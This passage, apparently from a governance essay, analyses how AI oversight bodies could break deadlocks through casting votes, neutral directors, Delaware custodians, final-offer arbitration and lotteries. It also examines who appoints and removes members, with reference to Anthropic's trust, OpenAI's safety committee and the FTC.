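Members who agree on audits are much less likely to agree on what should follow them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments and limit the speed of AI development, while Trump has rejected government limits on that development. If an audit found serious problems, members would have to decide what purpose the audits serve.

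## Tie-breakers, arbitrators and courts

When an oversight body is deadlocked, it can let the chair, a neutral extra member, an arbitrator or a judge decide, or it can leave the decision to chance. Any of these will end the deadlock, but the opposing camps will then fight over who gets to decide, because that person may settle every close question for years.

### Casting votes

A casting vote is a vote that the chair may use only to break a tie. The seven-member committee cannot tie on a yes-or-no question if everyone votes, but an absence, an abstention or an empty seat can leave it split three to three. A casting vote gives a second vote to a chair who has already voted as an ordinary member. The chair can then win every tie for their own camp, whether concerned or sceptical. That camp also gains from keeping the seventh member's seat empty.

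The Speaker of the UK House of Commons votes only to break ties and follows conventions that leave little discretion. The Speaker votes to allow further debate where that is possible, and otherwise against any change that lacks a majority. In April 2019 members tied 310 to 310 on whether to set aside another day for votes on Brexit options. The Speaker, John Bercow, voted no, saying that a majority should decide such a matter.

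A convention like this turns the casting vote into a default outcome. On the committee, a tied motion to publish a model's weights would fail no matter who chaired. The camps would have little reason to fight over the chair's tie-break, but the camp that preferred the default would still win every tie.

### Giant Food's tie-breaking director

A body can instead prevent ties by adding a neutral member. Two families tried this at the grocery company Giant Food, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's *Lehrman v. Cohen* (1966). The Cohens and the Lehrmans owned equal amounts of voting stock, and each family chose two of the four directors. After Samuel Lehrman died in 1949, his children quarrelled over his shares. The settlement let his son Jacob acquire all the Lehrman voting stock, and the Cohens insisted that it also add a fifth director to prevent deadlocks.

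The company issued a single special share with a par value of $10. It paid no dividends, but whoever held it could elect the fifth director. Both families approved the plan, and the share went to Joseph Danzansky, the company's lawyer since 1944, who used it to elect himself. For more than 14 years he attended meetings and voted on every issue, but he never had to break a tie between the two families' directors.

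On 1 October 1964 the stockholders voted to give Danzansky a 15-year executive contract at $67,600 a year, with options on 25,000 shares. The Cohens and Danzansky voted in favour, and Jacob Lehrman voted against. The same day, the board voted three to two to make Danzansky president in place of N. M. Cohen, with Danzansky casting the deciding vote over the opposition of both Lehrman directors.

Danzansky left the board that December and used the special share to choose his successor, a banker who had once been a Lehrman director. The new board confirmed Danzansky as president and approved his contract, with some changes, after the new director and one of the Lehrman directors reviewed it.

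Jacob Lehrman sued, but the court upheld the special share. Delaware law lets a company issue stock that carries votes but no real stake in the profits, and it lets stockholders decide in the certificate of incorporation how the company is managed. Lehrman argued that the other directors had unlawfully handed their duties to an arbitrator. The court replied that the stockholders had unanimously created the fifth directorship themselves, and it saw nothing wrong with a lawful plan to avoid "the paralyzing and often fatal consequences of a stalemate".

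Lehrman also claimed that making Danzansky president broke the families' agreement. The appeal did not cover that claim, so the court ruled that the tie-breaking share was legal without deciding whether Danzansky had used it properly.

The share meant to prevent deadlock allowed a sudden takeover because its terms did not limit its holder to breaking ties. The company had told investors in 1959 that the share's only purpose was to prevent deadlock, yet the fifth director could vote on anything, including his own promotion. Buying back the share required the votes of four of the five directors. Once the two Cohen directors supported Danzansky, the two Lehrman directors could not remove him, so he no longer needed to stay neutral.

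An oversight body could let its tie-breaker vote only on ties and bar that person from taking a job with the company for several years afterwards. It could also end the appointment every two years unless both camps renewed it, so that a tie-breaker who pleased only one camp would lose the post. But either camp could then leave the seat empty by rejecting every candidate, as the US did with the WTO's appeals court.

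### Choosing a neutral

In labour arbitration, an employer and a union can choose a neutral arbitrator by a method that neither side can block. The Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service, a US government agency, typically gives them a list of seven arbitrators, and they can take turns striking names until one is left.

Suppose the committee does the same with seven candidates who range from very worried about AI to not worried at all. The concerned camp strikes the three least worried, and the sceptics strike the three most worried. The fourth candidate gets the post, whichever camp strikes first. But the result depends heavily on who wrote the list. If five of the seven candidates are sceptics, the middle candidate will be a sceptic too. An outside body could write the list, or each camp could nominate three candidates and a court or university could nominate the seventh.

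An AI company that wants an arbitrator's decision to bind its board should also put the arrangement in its certificate of incorporation. In *Abercrombie v. Davies*, an earlier case that Lehrman relied on, an agreement required eight directors to send a dispute to an arbitrator if fewer than seven of them agreed. A Delaware court refused to enforce the agreement because only some of the stockholders had made it and it was not in the certificate.

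### Delaware's deadlock statute

Stockholders of a deadlocked company that has no tie-breaker can ask Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes, to appoint a custodian. The Delaware Code treats deadlocks among stockholders differently from deadlocks among directors. Stockholders are deadlocked if they are so divided that they have failed to replace directors whose terms are up, and nobody has to prove that this has harmed the company. FindLaw's *Del. Ct. May Appoint Custodian When Shareholder Deadlock Bars Election of Quorum* describes a family company where five outside directors left the board and only four feuding siblings remained. The stockholders then met and re-elected two of the siblings but could not fill the other two seats.

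A deadlock among directors must meet a stricter test. The board must be unable to get the votes it needs, the stockholders must be unable to end the division, and the division must be causing or threatening irreparable injury to the business. In either case, the custodian must normally keep the company running, but the court can order something else.

This law would be of limited use to people worried about AI risk. It covers harm to the business, such as lost staff and customers, but not harm to the public. If a deadlock leaves a dangerous but popular model on sale, the business may be doing very well. The test for directors also concerns the full board, so a split on a safety committee would not count if the board could still act. Only stockholders can apply, so a director who owns no shares cannot. In a nonprofit company without shares, the members take the stockholders' place, and if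 the nonprofit is a charity, the applicant must also notify Delaware's attorney general.

### How a profitable company came to be sold

The best-known use of the statute involved TransPerfect, a translation company with more than 3,500 employees. Elizabeth Elting and Philip Shawe founded it in 1992, when they were a couple. Elting owned 50 of the 100 shares and Shawe owned 49. Shawe's mother held the last one, which let the company claim the benefits of being majority-owned by women, but Shawe treated that share as his own. The bylaws provided for three directors unless the stockholders chose another number, but Elting and Shawe were the only directors.

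According to the Delaware Supreme Court's *Shawe and Shawe v. Elting* (2017), the founders held up each other's plans for acquisitions, hiring, pay and offices in what the trial judge called "mutual hostaging". Shawe secretly read Elting's emails and interfered with the payroll, while Elting refused to pay the lawyers defending the company in a patent case. The company stopped making acquisitions in 2013, although these had generally brought in at least 16.5% of its annual revenue. Elting sued in May 2014. Her law firm, Kramer Levin, explains in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Chancery Court's Decision* that she had no contract offering another way out.

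After a six-day trial, the judge appointed a custodian to mediate and put off his ruling while the founders negotiated. When they failed to settle, he rejected the option of doing nothing, because the feud was damaging the company. He also decided against appointing a permanent third director to break ties, because both founders were fairly young and the court might have had to supervise the company for decades. In August 2015 he ordered the custodian to sell the company.

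Shawe objected that TransPerfect was profitable, but the Supreme Court's majority replied that a profitable company can still suffer irreparable injury. Senior staff had testified that the feud was driving people away, and major clients had raised concerns. Shawe also argued that the statute did not allow a court to sell a solvent company against its owners' wishes. The majority held that he had raised this argument too late, and that it was wrong anyway because the statute lets the court give a custodian wider powers. One judge dissented, reading those powers more narrowly.

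The custodian, Robert Pincus, served as a third director in the meantime and approached about 97 possible buyers, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re TransPerfect Global, Inc* (2018). The two leading bidders were Shawe, who had fought the sale from the start, and the owner of TransPerfect's main competitor. Pincus chose Shawe, whose offer was worth $20 million more after tax than the competitor's previous one and kept nearly all the staff. Elting, who had asked for the sale, then opposed it. *Chancery OKs TransPerfect Buyout By Shawe* (Chiappardi, 2018) reports that the court approved the sale in February 2018 for $770 million. Elting was to receive about $287 million after tax. The Supreme Court affirmed the sale that May, according to Slator.

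The process took four years and ended with one of the two sides in full control. An AI company could not wait that long for a decision about a model, which would be obsolete by then. A court can also intervene in a more limited way. In *Kleinberg v. Aharon*, according to the law firm Morris James, the court gave a custodian limited powers to act as a director on a deadlocked board of six. The custodian was in effect a neutral extra member, and because a judge made the appointment, neither camp controlled it.

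The prospect of a custodian may also lead one side to act first. Marion Coster inherited half of UIP, a real estate investment company, and deadlocked with the owner of the other half. The board sold new stock, which cut Coster's stake below half and undermined her request for a custodian. In 2021 the Delaware Supreme Court ordered the trial court to reconsider the sale, because even a fairly priced sale may be improper if its purpose is to obstruct a stockholder's vote (Reynolds, *Delaware High Court Rules Shareholder Franchise Right Question Tops Entire Fairness Test*, 2021). The trial court upheld the sale again the next year, finding that the board had acted for both good and bad reasons (Taft, *Delaware Chancery Approves Deadlocked Board's Stock Issuance Designed to Dilute Shareholder Equity*, 2022). The Supreme Court agreed in 2023, allowing one side to break the deadlock in its own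 favour.

### Buy-sell clauses

Co-owners can avoid court by agreeing in advance on how one will buy out the other. In one such agreement, called a Texas shoot-out, one owner names a price and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at that price. The first owner has a reason to name a fair price, because they may end up either buying or selling at it.

Suppose one owner thinks half of the company is worth $40 million and the other thinks it is worth $60 million. If the first names a price of $50 million, the second will buy, and each will feel $10 million better off. The method works less well if one owner is much richer, because that owner can name a low price, knowing the other cannot afford to buy. The TransPerfect judge asked Pincus to consider a shoot-out, but Pincus recommended letting outsiders bid too, because that was more likely to raise the price.

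Most members of AI oversight bodies own no part of the company, so they have nothing to sell under a buy-sell clause. A rule that let one camp pay the other to resign would be little better than bribery, and members who resign without payment leave the decision to their opponents. Even if the members are shareholders, a buy-sell clause would tend to give the company to whoever expects the most profit from AI, and that person may well be the least worried about its dangers.

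### Final-offer arbitration

In conventional arbitration, each side makes its case and the arbitrator can impose any settlement. *An Analysis of Dual-Issue Final-Offer Arbitration* (Powers, 2015) describes the usual complaint that both sides take extreme positions because they expect the arbitrator to choose something in between. In 1966 Carl Stevens suggested final-offer arbitration, in which each side submits a proposal and the arbitrator must choose one without changing it, so an extreme proposal is likely to lose. Major League Baseball has used this method for salary disputes since the 1970s.

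Suppose the seven-member committee has agreed to delay a release but cannot agree for how long. Each camp proposes a number of days, and the arbitrator picks whichever is closer to the delay he or she considers fair. The camps don't know that figure, but they expect it to follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 60 days and a standard deviation, σ, of 20 days.

Steven Brams and Samuel Merrill showed in 1983 that, in equilibrium, each side's offer lies σ√(2π)/2, or about 1.25σ, from the mean, so the offers are about 2.5σ apart. In this example, the sceptics would propose 35 days and the concerned members would propose 85.

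To see why, suppose the concerned members asked for 86 days instead of 85. They have a 50% chance of winning, so the extra day gains them half a day on average. But it also raises the midpoint between the two offers by half a day, which lowers their chance of winning by about one percentage point. Losing means getting 35 days instead of 85, so that drop loses them half a day on average, which cancels the gain. If the offers were closer together, losing would matter less, and each camp would have a reason to ask for more.

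The offers get closer only if the arbitrator becomes more predictable. If σ falls to 10 days, the camps will propose about 47 and 73 days. The committee could make arbitrators more predictable by agreeing on criteria for a delay, or by having arbitrators publish their reasons.

The formula assumes that each side cares only about its average result. Powers cites an earlier finding that a more risk-averse side makes a less extreme offer. If the concerned members fear a short delay more than the sceptics fear a long one, they will ask for fewer than 85 days, so they will win more often but get a shorter delay when they do.

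Many disputes involve more than one issue, such as how long to delay and how much to test. Stevens warned that an arbitrator who had to choose between whole packages might face two unworkable ones. Powers disagreed, because a side that made an unreasonable demand on one issue could lose the whole package. In his model, both sides value the two issues on the same scale. If the arbitrator is equally unpredictable on both issues, and the correlation between them is 0.5, the two sides' offers on each issue are about 2.2σ apart, compared with 2.5σ when the arbitrator decides each issue separately.

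### Does arbitration stop people from bargaining?

Arbitration is meant to be a last resort, so it does harm if it makes people give up on negotiating. *A Comparison of Conventional, Final-Offer, and "Combined" Arbitration for Dispute Resolution* (Dickinson, 2004) tested this with 48 pairs of students, who bargained over $2 in two-minute rounds. If they failed to agree, both got nothing in some rounds, and a computer arbitrated in others. The students failed to agree more often in the rounds with arbitration.

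Final-offer arbitration did not solve the problem, since Dickinson's students took at least as many disputes to a final-offer arbitrator as to a conventional one. Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues (1990) had found the same in *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems*. But they also found that people settled more often when they were less sure what a conventional arbitrator would award.

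Dickinson attributes this to optimism. In related experiments, the side that wanted a low award expected the arbitrator to favour 466 on average, and the side that wanted a high one expected 524, when the true average was 500. Negotiators in his experiments learned about the arbitrator from lists of past decisions, so giving both sides the same facts may not be enough to align their expectations. Two camps, each already convinced that the other is wrong about AI, could easily be more optimistic about the arbitrator than these students were.

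Final-offer arbitration may lead to fewer disputes if the two sides submit their offers before bargaining. In *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration*, Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening (2024) ran 1,530 negotiations in which one side knew more about the facts than the other. Under conventional arbitration, 41% ended in a dispute. Under final-offer arbitration, 56% did when the sides submitted their offers after bargaining, as in most earlier experiments, but only 37% did when they submitted them first. The difference between 37% and 41% was not statistically significant, so submitting offers first seems to remove the higher dispute rate of final-offer arbitration without making it clearly better than conventional arbitration.

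The same experiment found some weak evidence that the less informed side did worst when the offers came last. On an oversight body, outside members usually know less about a model than the company does. The committee should therefore have both camps submit their offers two weeks before the arbitrator rules, which is also the American Arbitration Association's default. It should also require the company to give both camps the same test results before they submit their offers.

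These experiments all differ from a committee in who loses from a deadlock. When Dickinson's students had no arbitrator and failed to agree, both lost money. On a deadlocked committee, the camp that likes the default outcome loses nothing, so the risk of losing before an arbitrator gives it a new reason to compromise. Arbitration could therefore help a deadlocked committee more than it helped in the laboratory, although nobody seems to have tested this on a body that oversees AI.

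### What an arbitrator can settle

Final-offer arbitration suits questions about amounts, such as the length of a delay, the hours of outside testing or the number of customers in a trial. The arbitrator can compare the proposals with what the committee did for earlier models. Both camps can accept either proposal, and the committee can correct a mistake by extending the delay or ordering more tests.

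Final-offer arbitration does not suit the question of how likely a catastrophe is, because the result can depend on how the committee measures the distance between estimates. Suppose the concerned camp submits 5%, the sceptics submit 0.01%, and the arbitrator privately believes the risk is 1%. The sceptics win if the committee uses subtraction, since 1% is closer to 0.01% than to 5%. If it uses ratios, the concerned camp wins, because 1% is a fifth of 5% but 100 times 0.01%. With a break-even point of 0.1%, subtraction would force the arbitrator to endorse a figure well below that point despite believing the risk was ten times above it.

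There are also few past cases to guide the arbitrator, and no ruling would change what members believe. An arbitrator can settle a dispute over a delay by choosing 35 days, because the company can carry that out, but choosing a risk estimate of 0.01% would not make it accurate.

Final-offer arbitration is little use for a decision with only two options, such as whether to publish a model's weights. Neither camp can offer a more moderate version, so the arbitrator just casts the deciding vote, and nobody can undo publication. If the camps can first agree to keep the weights private for now, they could ask an arbitrator how long the committee should wait before reconsidering.

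### Drawing lots

A lottery is the only tie-breaker that neither camp can influence. It is quick, gives both sides an equal chance and leaves the loser with no one to blame. The political theorist Peter Stone argues in *The Luck of the Draw* (2011) that lotteries are valuable because they keep bad reasons, such as favouritism, out of a decision. Because they also keep out good reasons, he thinks they are appropriate when good reasons cannot settle the matter.

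Some US states settle tied elections by lottery, even when the stakes are high. In January 2018 Virginia officials decided a tied race for the state's House of Delegates by drawing a name from a bowl. The Republican, David Yancey, won, giving his party a 51 to 49 majority. The voters were evenly divided, so neither candidate had a better claim to the seat. Voters also had a chance to reverse the result two years later, which they took.

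A tied vote on releasing an AI model is different, because one side may be badly wrong about the danger. On the committee's figures, the concerned members would expect a coin toss to cause 24,500 deaths, while the sceptics would expect it to save 450 lives. A tie is not evidence that releasing the model and holding it back are equally good, and the members might learn which is better from another month of testing.

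Lotteries also encourage members to create ties. Suppose a motion to publish a model's weights is losing by four votes to three. If its three supporters can persuade one opponent to abstain, they get a 50% chance of publication. They would have no chance under a rule that tied motions fail. If the committee tied on the motion every month and tossed a coin each time, it would have a 94% chance of publishing the weights within four months. A body that uses lotteries should therefore allow only one draw on each question, and no draws on irreversible decisions.

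A random draw is more useful for smaller questions, such as whose evaluator tests a model first. The camps can also use one to choose the arbitrator. They could agree on a panel of ten people at the start of the year and draw one name for each dispute, so that neither camp could pick an arbitrator to suit the case. If the ten have very different views, the camps will find it harder to predict the award, and their final offers will be further apart. But on Ashenfelter and colleagues' evidence, they may also be more willing to settle before the arbitrator chooses.

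## Who appoints, removes and can overrule the members

A voting rule protects a minority only while its members keep their seats and the company has to obey the result. Suppose the seven-member committee needs five votes to publish a model's weights, and only the three sceptics are in favour. A chief executive who can replace members can get the five votes by replacing two of the other members with sceptics. If the chief executive can add seats, two more sceptics are enough under a rule that requires "five votes", but a rule that requires "two thirds" takes five more. If the committee only gives advice, the chief executive can publish the weights without changing its membership.

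Anthropic and OpenAI have each given an outside group power over the company's board, partly to prevent this. How well either arrangement works depends largely on who chooses the group and who can overrule it.

### Anthropic's seven board seats

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh stockholders' financial interests against a public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, sets out the rest of its structure, including a plan for five classes of stock.

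| Class | Who holds it | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, including elections for the other directors |
| A | The public and other investors, including the founders | The rest of the general vote |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
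| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, added a price range but did not change the powers of the trust or the founders.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, under which the trust would elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first and eventually three. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston quotes Anthropic's announcement that trust-appointed directors became a majority on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. Another of the trust's directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. His departure ended the majority, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three by stockholders, and his seat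 was still empty in October.

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, explains why the empty seat matters. Under the charter Anthropic adopted in September 2026, the chief executive breaks a tied board vote if he is a director and has no conflict of interest. When all seven directors vote, the trust's four can outvote the other three. Because a resignation left one of the trust's seats empty, the same split is now a three-to-three tie that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, decides, so the other directors can prevail.

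The directors may never have split that way, since they don't have to vote with whoever elected them. The tie-break may also be temporary, because loops expected Anthropic to amend its charter again just before the offering. Still, an oversight body with a similar rule should fill vacancies quickly or let a departing member serve until a successor arrives.

Vacancies matter even more on small committees. In late October, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Under Delaware's default rules, a committee of two can act only if both members agree. According to the same report, Anthropic had put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that handles board nominations. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors on that committee, but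 they exempt companies where one holder controls the board, as the trust does.

### How the trust chooses its members

The trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to a description quoted by loops. In late October the members were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust and runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke; and astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. Anthropic (2026) describes trustees as independent of its management and investors, and they own none of its shares.

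Kahn reports that the fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that he did anything improper. But a trustee who might want a job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. As with tie-breaking directors, a temporary ban on taking such jobs would help, though some good candidates might then refuse to serve.

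One-year terms make it easy to remove a trustee, whether for performing badly or for disagreeing with the others. If the trust decides by simple majority, three trustees could decline to re-elect the other two and choose replacements who share their opinions. Within a year, they would control all five votes, and with them the power to replace a majority of Anthropic's board. Staggering the terms so that no more than one or two end in the same year would slow this down, but the terms would have to be longer than a year.

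Four trustees deciding by simple majority can also split two to two over whom to put on the board. The seat would then stay empty, which under the September charter would leave the chief executive with the power to break the board's ties.

Both examples depend on the trust's voting rule, which Anthropic's public description does not specify beyond "a vote of the Trustees". When loops wrote, the trust agreement was private, as was a related voting agreement that could in principle oblige the trust to elect particular people. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the share-offering documents filed four days later included 33 exhibits. These documents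 made the structure much clearer. Before the filing, outsiders could not check how easily a few trustees could change the board.

Accounts also differ on the trust's power over particular decisions. Bilanz reported that the trust could block important decisions. According to loops, the charter gives the trust advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, presumably so that it can act through its directors. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, reports that, according to the October filing, trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. If so, a trustee who wanted to stop a release would have to persuade the directors or replace them.

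The trust's power to choose directors is also little evidence of how cautious those directors will be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judges that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. None of the four trustees became known through AI safety research, and any of them could turn out to be concerned, sceptical or undecided about catastrophic risk. If the trust is supposed to protect the public from dangerous models, the trustees' views on that danger matter at least as much as their independence.

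### Who can overrule the founders and the trust

The founders' single share gives them 50.1% of the general vote if most of them agree, so public stockholders cannot defeat them even by voting unanimously. If most of them cannot agree, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. A deadlock therefore leaves the decision to the other stockholders, which gives the founders a good reason to compromise, because none of them can rely on the default outcome.

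They would still have some influence if they failed to agree. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, together roughly a tenth of the company. Rijo reports that Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities.

The founders' share of the vote lapses if fewer than three of the seven remain at their company for 90 days. According to Popular AI, a majority of the founders still at the company decides how to use that share. If that is right, and only three are left, two people could direct 50.1% of the vote.

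The founders' share does not let them choose the trust's directors. More importantly, Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the company had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. A Harvard Law paper, which Fortune (2026) described in June, concluded that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust.

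The power to overrule Anthropic's trust does not seem to come from the charter. loops found that the September version let the trust's share become ordinary stock only if the trust agreed, and inferred that the trust agreement must say how the trust can be dissolved. After reading the October filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust, which would mean that insiders are now best placed to override Anthropic's outside check.

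There is a reasonable case for some power to overrule the trustees. Trustees who choose their own successors answer to nobody, and without an override a small group with bad judgement could run a very powerful company indefinitely. Employees may also know more than investors about the dangers of a model. But most employees own shares too, and all depend on the company for their jobs. The trust would be most useful if the trustees wanted to stop a profitable release that the staff believed in, and that is also when the founders and employees would have the strongest motive to overrule them.

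A delay would make the override safer. For example, the founders and employees might have to vote twice, six months apart, and the trust would keep its powers until the second vote. They could still remove a trust that had gone badly wrong, but they couldn't use the override just to get one model released.

### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

OpenAI relies on a nonprofit foundation instead of a trust. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, set conditions for allowing the change. The foundation keeps the sole power to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' profits.

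The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation and can require the company to halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. This power is much more direct than the Anthropic trust's, since the committee can stop a release without replacing anyone.

When the states approved the change, every director of the foundation except Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, also sat on the company's board, so the directors were mostly overseeing themselves. The states allowed this overlap but required at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, to be off the company's board within a year. Kolter can attend the company's board meetings as an observer. Two outsiders can report a problem, but the other directors can easily outvote them.

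Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board and the committee in September 2026, shortly before that deadline. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. These estimates imply that the risk rises to about 6% a year in the second and third years. He called the numbers subjective and said they did not come from a precise model.

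These estimates would put Christiano in the concerned camp, but they do not show how he would vote on a release, because they cover the whole industry and a single OpenAI model may add only a little to the total risk. He wrote that neither the industry nor OpenAI was on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that he hoped to help OpenAI do better. He was encouraged that the committee's other members took the issue seriously. Those members have not published comparable estimates, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee is divided into camps.

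Kolter testified that the committee has delayed releases, but public accounts of its powers do not cover how many votes a halt requires, how members voted or what happens after a tie. If the committee follows Delaware's default rules and has four members, all present, stopping a release would take three votes, and a tie would let the release go ahead. It would still take three votes if Christiano's arrival increased the committee to five.

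Adding a fifth member can therefore change decisions a lot, even if the voting rule stays the same. Suppose each of the original four has a 50% chance of wanting to stop a particular release, independently of the others. They would stop it 31% of the time. Adding a fifth member who always wanted to stop releases would raise that to 69%, because only two of the other four would have to agree, instead of three. This example is simplified, since Christiano is unlikely to vote that way every time and the others' opinions are unlikely to be independent.

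A majority of the foundation's board could probably reverse that effect. Delaware law normally lets a board decide who sits on its committees, and the states' conditions protect the committee's powers more clearly than any member's seat. A better rule would give members a fixed term on the committee and allow removal only for a stated reason, such as leaking secrets.

The foundation's power to replace the company's directors also weakens the requirement for a two-thirds vote to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive. A majority of the foundation's board could reach two thirds by appointing new company directors who supported the dismissal, without persuading any of the existing ones. That may be desirable, since the foundation is supposed to be in charge, but it means the difficulty of dismissing the chief executive depends on both boards' rules.

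The states can enforce the conditions, which makes the conditions stronger than a company's promise to itself, but the states can also agree to change them. Fortune quoted one observer who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked for changes, should its structure make it hard to sell shares at a good price. The committee's ability to stop a dangerous model therefore depends partly on whether future attorneys general keep and enforce the conditions.

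### Staggered terms

Staggered terms end at different times, so nobody can replace the whole body at once. A company with nine directors might elect three each year for three-year terms. An investor who won every contest would have three seats after the first election and a majority only after the second.

Staggered terms work only if members are protected from removal between elections. Delaware law lets stockholders remove directors on a staggered board only for cause, such as misconduct, unless the company's certificate provides otherwise. Without that protection, an investor could dismiss the remaining six directors without waiting for their terms to end.

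Anthropic plans to adopt staggered terms, but only after the founders' special share is gone. KSL reports that the board would then split into three groups of similar size, each serving three years. Until then, the founders can stop any outside investor from winning the seats that the trust does not fill. After that, an investor who won all of those seats would still face a majority chosen by the trust. The staggered terms would therefore matter most if the trust had also lost its power. KSL reports that Anthropic has planned for that possibility. The terms would do little to restrain the trust if it could still remove its own directors at will.

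The best evidence on staggered terms comes from company takeovers. Lucian Bebchuk, John Coates and Guhan Subramanian (2002) studied hostile bids made in the late 1990s and found that an effective staggered board raised the average target's chance of staying independent from 34% to 61%. Staggered terms therefore make it harder to take control, which is what an oversight body would want from them.

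Researchers disagree about whether staggered boards are good for companies. Bebchuk and Alma Cohen found in 2005 that companies with staggered boards tended to be worth less, which fits the theory that secure directors serve themselves. But companies that are already weak may be more likely to protect their boards. In 2017 Martijn Cremers, Lubomir Litov and Simone Sepe followed companies over several decades and found that value tended to rise after a company adopted a staggered board and fall after it dropped one. They suggested that directors' security helps companies make long-term commitments, such as to research. A 2018 review by Yakov Amihud, Markus Schmid and Steven Davidoff Solomon found no significant effect overall after accounting for other differences between companies.

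These studies of value all measure a company's worth to its stockholders. An AI oversight body may have to reduce that worth by holding back a profitable model, so a finding that directors who are hard to remove lower share prices would not settle whether the body's members should be hard to remove. The evidence on takeovers is more relevant, although it concerns buyers who want control of a company rather than people who want to change one decision.

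Slow replacement can also give new members time to learn about an organization before they hold a majority. In 2010 Air Products, which was trying to buy its rival, the gas supplier Airgas, won three seats on Airgas's staggered board. It also persuaded stockholders to move the next annual meeting up to January, four months later, so that it could win three more. Delaware's Supreme Court struck down that change because it would have cut short the other directors' terms. Meanwhile, the three new directors had examined the company's finances and agreed with the existing board that Air Products' offer was too low. If Air Products had been able to fill a majority of the seats at once, its nominees might have approved the offer before learning much about the company.

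Staggered terms protect a small, divided committee less well. Suppose the sceptics hold three seats on the seven-member committee, one seat comes up each year, and an appointer who favours the sceptics takes over the choice of members. The first time a non-sceptic's seat comes up, the appointer gives the sceptics a fourth vote, which is enough under simple majority rule. Under a five-vote rule, they need two such seats, which takes at least a year longer. If three seats came up together and non-sceptics held two of them, the sceptics would have five votes at once.

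However, staggered seven-year terms could keep most members in place through several generations of models, even if their views about AI had become badly out of date. Three-year terms, with two or three seats renewed each year, are a more sensible compromise in a field that changes this fast. The body can then protect irreversible decisions with a high voting threshold rather than very long terms.

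### Removing commissioners

Public commissions often combine fixed terms with a limit on how many members may come from one party. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, has five seats, and no party may hold more than three. Its commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms. By statute, a president may remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and in 1935 the Supreme Court upheld that restriction in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*.

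In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the commission's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of those faults. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts. That September, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the dismissal could take effect while it considered the case. In December 2025 it heard argument on whether to overrule *Humphrey's Executor* and whether courts could reinstate a dismissed official.

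A president who can dismiss commissioners at will can turn a balanced commission into a one-party commission without breaking the party-balance rule. The FTC's statute caps the number of commissioners from one party but does not require a president to fill the other seats. After the dismissal of both Democrats, the FTC had only Republican members and still satisfied the cap.

Dismissals can also influence the members who remain. A commissioner who expects to lose the job after an unwelcome vote may change that vote without outsiders ever knowing. Defenders of dismissal at will usually argue that voters can hold a president responsible for what a commission does, but cannot easily hold independent commissioners responsible. This argument is serious in AI policy, where a group of experts could be wrong about the risk for years. But it is a better reason to let elected leaders change a policy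 than to keep a law that promises balance while letting one side dismiss the other's members.

The effect of such a purge on the seven-member committee depends on the voting rule. If the three concerned members are dismissed and not replaced, the three sceptics and the seventh member still have four votes. If decisions need a majority of all seven seats, those four can pass anything they all agree on. If decisions need five votes, they can pass nothing.

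Whether that is an improvement depends on what happens by default when the body cannot act. If models are held back, the purge blocks every release, and whoever ordered it has a reason to fill the empty seats. If models can be released, the purge removes all oversight, much as the lack of a quorum stopped enforcement at the Federal Election Commission.

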